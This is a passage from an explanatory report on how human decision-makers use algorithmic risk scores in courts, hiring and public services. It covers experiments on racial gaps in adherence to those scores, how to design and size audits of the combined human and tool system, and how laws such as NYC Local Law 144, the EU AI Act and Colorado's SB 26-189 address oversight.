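*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen's second experiment with laypeople, compares remedies most directly. Some participants only saw the risk score beside the defendant's profile. Others estimated the risk before seeing the score and then revised their estimate. A third group learned after each case whether the defendant had missed court or been rearrested.

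In the table, accuracy gained is how much participants improved on people who saw no score, as a share of the improvement they would have made by always copying the score. The next column is the difference between Black and white defendants in how much high scores influenced participants. The last column is the difference between the two groups in how far participants' estimates were above or below the score on average.

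| How participants used the score | Accuracy gained | Racial gap in influence | Racial gap in departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw it beside the profile | 46% | 0.38 | 2.3 points |
| Made their own estimate first | 60% | 0.07 | 0.6 points |
| Learned the outcome after each case | 1% | 0.38 | 4.1 points |

Making their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's score reduced the racial gap in the score's influence on participants by 82 percent and the gap in their departures from the score by 74 percent. The 82 percent figure probably overstates the benefit, because Green and Chen measured influence on these participants from their own first estimates, which leaves out any racial bias already in those estimates. Departures are easier to compare because the researchers calculated them the same way for all participants.

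The most promising remedy that Green and Chen tested was having people make their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's score. A court could try this by having judges record a provisional decision before the score appears. Those records would also give an evaluator some evidence of what judges would have done without advice. Participants' first estimates were more accurate than those of people who never saw a score, apparently because they had learned from earlier scores, so the records would not fully replace a control group. The extra step also takes time, and nobody has shown that judges who make dozens of quick decisions would respond as these participants did.

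Showing participants the outcomes worked less well than showing them only the score. After learning the first outcome, many participants moved their estimates towards 0 or 100 percent, as if a correct estimate had to match what happened in a single case. The share whose estimates matched the score fell from 43 percent on the first case to an average of 26 percent afterwards.

Feedback on individual cases would show real judges mainly their mistaken releases, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, hearing about a violent crime by someone on release made the less accurate judges harsher but no more accurate. Summaries of hundreds of cases might work better, but the experiment did not test them.

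Green and Chen also tested showing participants which facts had raised or lowered the score. This could reduce the double-counting of criminal history and housing that Goh and colleagues identified among New York judges. But participants who saw the explanation still departed from the score in significantly different directions for Black and white defendants. So did participants whose forms started with the tool's estimate filled in.

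### Showing people the tool's bias

An explanation can also tell people how biased the tool is. General awareness of bias has had little clear effect so far. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals who knew that their tool might discriminate followed it as often as others followed a fair one. The reported benefit of taking an implicit association test before screening résumés was uncertain.

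*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested more specific information in a parole experiment. The participants were 48 Americans without professional experience, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each person decided whether to grant parole without advice, with a recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing the size and direction of the AI's racial bias. The order of the three conditions varied.

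The researchers based the profiles on real criminal records but changed the race and sex, so that every group had the same mix of records and reoffending. They added photographs to make the profiles more realistic. They balanced the recommendations to be right half the time, and used a random number generator to produce the bias shown in the charts.

| | No advice | Advice | Advice and bias chart |
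|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Racial gap in parole denials | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Racial gap in false positives | 39.6 points | 19.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Racial gap in false negatives | 34.4 points | 26.0 points | 19.8 points |

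Seven of the ten gaps by race or sex differed significantly across the conditions after correction for multiple tests. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer than they were without any aid, and marginally fairer than they were with advice alone.

A simpler explanation is that participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition. The researchers ignored the direction of each participant's gap, so a 25-point gap counted as 25 whether it favoured white or Black candidates. Chance gaps therefore could not cancel out across participants, and they are larger when people make fewer decisions. Someone with no racial bias who is right 60 percent of the time would show an average racial gap in accuracy of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps were 27, 17 and 11.

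The researchers report that their pre-study simulation found no significant effect of the unequal numbers. That is hard to reconcile with the results, which closely match what chance would produce. The accuracy gap by sex also fell from 24.5 to 11.0 points, about as much as the racial gap, although the charts showed only racial bias. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the charts reduced bias.

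Participants' denials of parole were also correct more often with the charts (63 percent) than with advice alone (53 percent) or without advice (45 percent). Small numbers may explain this too. Half of the candidates reoffended, so anyone who is right 60 percent of the time overall must be right in more than half of their denials. The 45 percent average therefore suggests that participants who rarely or never denied parole pulled it down.

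The other results were null or unfavourable. The charts did not significantly change overall accuracy, participants' confidence or how often they agreed with the AI (57 percent of the time with the charts and 59 percent without). Participants found the system harder to use with the charts, rating its usability 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for advice alone. They correctly identified the amount of bias in the charts 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent of the time.

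A better test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition and record which group each gap favoured. The charts should also show the advice tool's real bias, so that participants who understood them could correct for it.

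## Running an audit of the combined system and meeting legal rules

An agency should plan its audit before staff see any advice. Once a tool is in daily use, it is hard to find out what staff would have decided without it. An auditor who has already seen the results may also unintentionally choose the comparison that makes the agency look best or worst.

### Planning, logging and piloting

The plan should specify which decisions and groups the audit will compare, and whether the baseline is staff working without the tool or the tool alone. It should also specify the outcome to measure and how large a gap would lead the agency to act.

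Planning the audit in advance limits false alarms. An audit that compares four groups with a fifth, on two kinds of advice, in three courthouses, involves 24 comparisons. Even if every judge treated all groups alike, the chance of at least one statistically significant gap would be about 70 percent if the comparisons were independent. The plan should name one or two main comparisons, and the auditor should check any other surprising result on new cases.

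The software should record the advice, the tool's version and the time the decision-maker sees the score. Nobody should be able to edit that record. If staff can choose whether to open the score, the log should show whether they did. The agency also needs to know each person's group, which it can store where decision-makers don't see it.

The next step is a silent pilot, in which the tool scores real cases but staff do not see the results. The pilot shows how often staff decisions match the tool's results for each group when staff haven't seen them. It can also expose technical faults like the one that dropped parts of families' histories in Allegheny County. Finally, it shows how much decision-makers differ from one another, which affects how many cases the audit needs.

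Where the law permits, the agency should then give staff the advice in a randomly chosen half of cases. This is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the advice helps, and the agency should state in its plan what evidence of harm would end the experiment early. Where the law requires judges to receive the advice, as Kentucky's did, a court could still randomise how they receive it, for example by having some judges record a provisional decision before they see it.

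### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose judges follow release advice for 85 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B. The number of cases needed from each group is

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ d²,

where p and q are the two adherence rates and d is the gap between them. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, meaning that the audit would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. Here

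n = 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 900.

The 900 cases must all involve the same kind of advice. If the tool recommends release for 70 percent of people, the audit needs about 1,300 scored cases from each group to get 900 with that recommendation.

Finding out whether the advice changed the gap takes far more cases. The auditor has to compare the gap with advice to the gap without it, which requires four sets of cases instead of two. Detecting a 5-point change takes about 1,800 cases in each set, or 7,200 in total. The Dane County trial could reliably detect only a change of about 11 points or more in the racial gap in signature bonds.

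Both calculations treat every case as independent, but decisions by the same judge tend to resemble each other. The intra-judge correlation measures this as the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between judges. If each judge decides m cases and the correlation is ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 cases per judge and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98.

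| What the audit should detect | Independent cases | 50 cases per judge, correlation 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-point adherence gap | 900 per group | 1,800 per group (about 70 judges) |
| A 5-point change in the gap due to advice | 1,800 in each of four sets | 3,600 in each of four sets (about 290 judges) |

A correlation of 0.02 may be too low. It corresponds to judges whose adherence rates typically lie about 6 points from the average. Judges differed much more in the RAND study, which implies a correlation nearer 0.1 and a factor of about 6.

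However, this penalty applies in full only when all of a judge's cases fall in the same set, as when a court gives advice to only some judges and each judge mostly sees one group. If every judge hears cases from both groups, with and without advice, the auditor can compare cases within each judge's caseload. That comparison cancels out the judge's general strictness, so the audit needs many extra cases only if the gap itself varies between judges. This is a strong reason to randomise cases rather than judges, although judges may then apply what they learn from cases with advice to cases without it.

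### What small groups allow

When one group is small, extra cases from the larger group help only up to a point. If group B makes up 10 percent of cases, detecting the same gap between 85 and 80 percent takes about 550 cases from group B and 4,900 from group A. Together, that is about three times the total needed when the groups are equal in size.

An audit with only 100 cases from each group can reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. Suppose it finds adherence of 83 percent for group A and 80 percent for group B. The margin of error on that 3-point gap is about 11 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 8 points in favour of group B to 14 points in favour of group A. The agency would be wrong to report that it found no disparity. With 900 cases per group, the margin is about 3.5 points, and an observed gap of 1 point would be good evidence that the true gap is below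 5.

Even finding no overrides proves little when a group is small. If judges follow release advice in all 30 of a group's cases, their true rate of harsh overrides could still be about 10 percent.

When a group is small, an auditor may still have enough data to rule out a very large gap. Combining several years of data will narrow the range of plausible gaps if the tool and its rules stayed the same. The auditor can also read the file behind every override. Merging several minorities into one category is riskier, because a 10-point gap against one group can cancel out a 10-point gap in favour of another.

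### Analysing the results and repeating the audit

The analysis should separate harsh from lenient overrides within each group, as in an override table, and also compare the final decisions. A single overall rate could hide a wide gap between groups. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making*, a September 2025 paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The paper reasonably treats this as a reason to ask whether officers were exercising their own judgment. But the overall rate would also be 95 percent if officers followed every recommendation for 90 percent of the women and only half of the recommendations for the other 10 percent.

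Agencies that cannot review every file can review a sample. The European Union paper recommends sampling that represents different groups and focuses more on high-risk cases. An auditor who samples some cases more heavily must correct for this when estimating rates. Suppose staff make 1,000 decisions, including 100 overrides, and the auditor reads all the overrides and a tenth of the other files. More than half of the 190 files read will be overrides, although the true rate is 10 percent. To recover that rate, the auditor must count each file without an override ten times.

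The agency should repeat the audit every year, and sooner if it changes the tool, its cut-offs or the rules for overriding it. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia relied on their tools less over time, so a result from the first few months may not last. The paper also recommends regular audits by outsiders, and describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux to limit auditors' terms so that they don't become too close to the agency.

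### What the legal rules test

A rule could cover the tool's output, how people review it, or the final decisions for each group. The main rules on automated decisions mostly cover one of the first two.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Tool's output | Reviewer's conduct | Final decisions by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Yes, through a bias audit | No | No |
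| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Applies from December 2, 2027 | Yes, through duties on data and accuracy | Yes | No |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Due to apply from January 1, 2027 | Documentation, but no bias test | Yes, when someone requests a review | No |

General discrimination law can still apply to the final decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a report for the Council of Europe, identifies discrimination law and data protection law as the two most relevant legal tools against discriminatory AI. But detecting an adherence gap requires comparing many decisions, and a person who suspects discrimination usually sees only one.

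New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first American law to regulate automated hiring tools in order to combat discrimination, according to the city's Public Advocate in *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). An employer must have an independent auditor test a covered tool for bias within the year before using it, and must publish a summary. The auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects or highly scores people of different sexes and races.

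An employer can publish a reassuring audit and still hire unevenly. Suppose a tool shortlists 40 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.88. Recruiters then interview only shortlisted candidates, choosing 80 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women. That makes 32 men and 21 women, a ratio of 0.66, but an audit of the tool would still show 0.88. The city department that enforces the law has become more aggressive in general, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement would lead to more audits, but they would still measure only the tool's selections.

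**The European Union.** The AI Act treats recruitment, credit scoring and some uses in policing and the courts as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers, the organisations that use them, must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, a 2026 amendment moved the date for listed uses to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

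The duties themselves did not change, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. They require overseers to be able to recognise automation bias, which is a different problem from selective adherence. They do not require deployers to compare adherence across groups. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is too short for an annual audit.

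Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required organisations to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), focuses on notice and individual rights (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The list does not mention bail or sentencing.

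Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the organisation must explain the tool's role. The person may then ask for a "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not default to the tool's output. These rules require more of a review than most agencies' override forms do, but they apply to one case at a time.

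A right to review can widen a gap between groups if one group uses it more. Suppose an employer rejects 100 people from each of two groups. Forty people from group A and 12 from group B request a review, and reviewers reverse a quarter of the decisions they review in each group. Ten people from group A and three from group B benefit, even though the reviewers treated both groups alike. An audit should therefore record who requests a review as well as whose rejection is reversed.

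The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the law also voids contract terms that indemnify a company for its own discriminatory acts involving such technology. This gives employers and vendors a reason to find out how much of a disparity came from the tool and how much from the people using it. The law requires organisations to keep compliance records for three years, but it does not specifically require them to record advice and decisions by group.

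The timing and detailed rules of Colorado's law were still unsettled in late 2026. When the governor signed it in May, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay it. The detailed rules were still in draft at a hearing on October 26. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a business lobby's submission asking for more time, the attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt.

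California's new rules, which also start on January 1, 2027, can leave the combined system unexamined. They apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A business can avoid them if a reviewer understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter could meet all of those conditions and still follow the tool's advice more often for one group than another.

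### Does requiring human oversight help?

Ben Green, who co-authored the experiments with laypeople, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. In his view, people often cannot notice and correct a tool's errors as these policies expect, yet having a reviewer makes a flawed or controversial tool look safe enough to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for its failures.

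The Polish government's system for profiling unemployed people, used from 2014 to 2019, fits the first step. It sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, which would have looked like a human safeguard to an official who read only the written policy. But the advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The European Union paper concludes that the advisers could not meaningfully supervise the system.

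Green's first step does not hold everywhere. In Dane and Allegheny Counties, people's decisions were better in some respects than their tool's advice would have been. The second step is harder to test because it depends on whether agencies would have rejected a poor tool if they could not have promised human review, and none of the experiments on adherence measured that.

Regulators who favour oversight also have a reasonable case. Someone who reviews a decision before it takes effect can prevent harm that a later audit would only record, and can deal with unusual circumstances, such as contradictory income records in a benefits claim. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper accepts this case provided that reviewers have a way to intervene, enough information, real authority and the intention to protect the people affected.

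These conditions are necessary, but meeting them does not show that reviewers treat groups alike. A judge can have a clear display, a full file and complete authority and still override release advice more often for Black defendants. The paper partly recognises this problem by defining effective oversight by its effect on outcomes and calling for standard ways to measure that effect. It also adopts Green's view that oversight cannot fix an inherently flawed system, and cites him in recommending public evaluation and approval before deployment. The most defensible policy combines the two positions. An agency should have to justify the tool first, then show with data that its reviewers improve decisions for each group.

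### What an audit report should contain

At a minimum, the published report should include:

- the tool's version and cut-offs, the dates covered, and the number of people in each group who received no advice
- the number of cases for every combination of advice and final decision in each group, so that readers can calculate the rates themselves
- the adherence gap for each kind of advice, before and after adjusting for the score, and the part that remains when the auditor compares people who had the same decision-maker
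- how often staff agreed with the tool when they could not see its advice, or a plain statement that the audit cannot show whether the advice influenced anyone
- final decision rates for each group, beside those of staff without the tool and of the tool alone
- error rates for each group where the data allow them, with the assumptions used to fill in missing outcomes
- a margin of error for every gap, and the smallest gap the audit could reliably have detected
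- the date of the original plan, any departures from it, and who carried out and paid for the audit
- what the agency will change, which official is responsible, and when the next audit will take place
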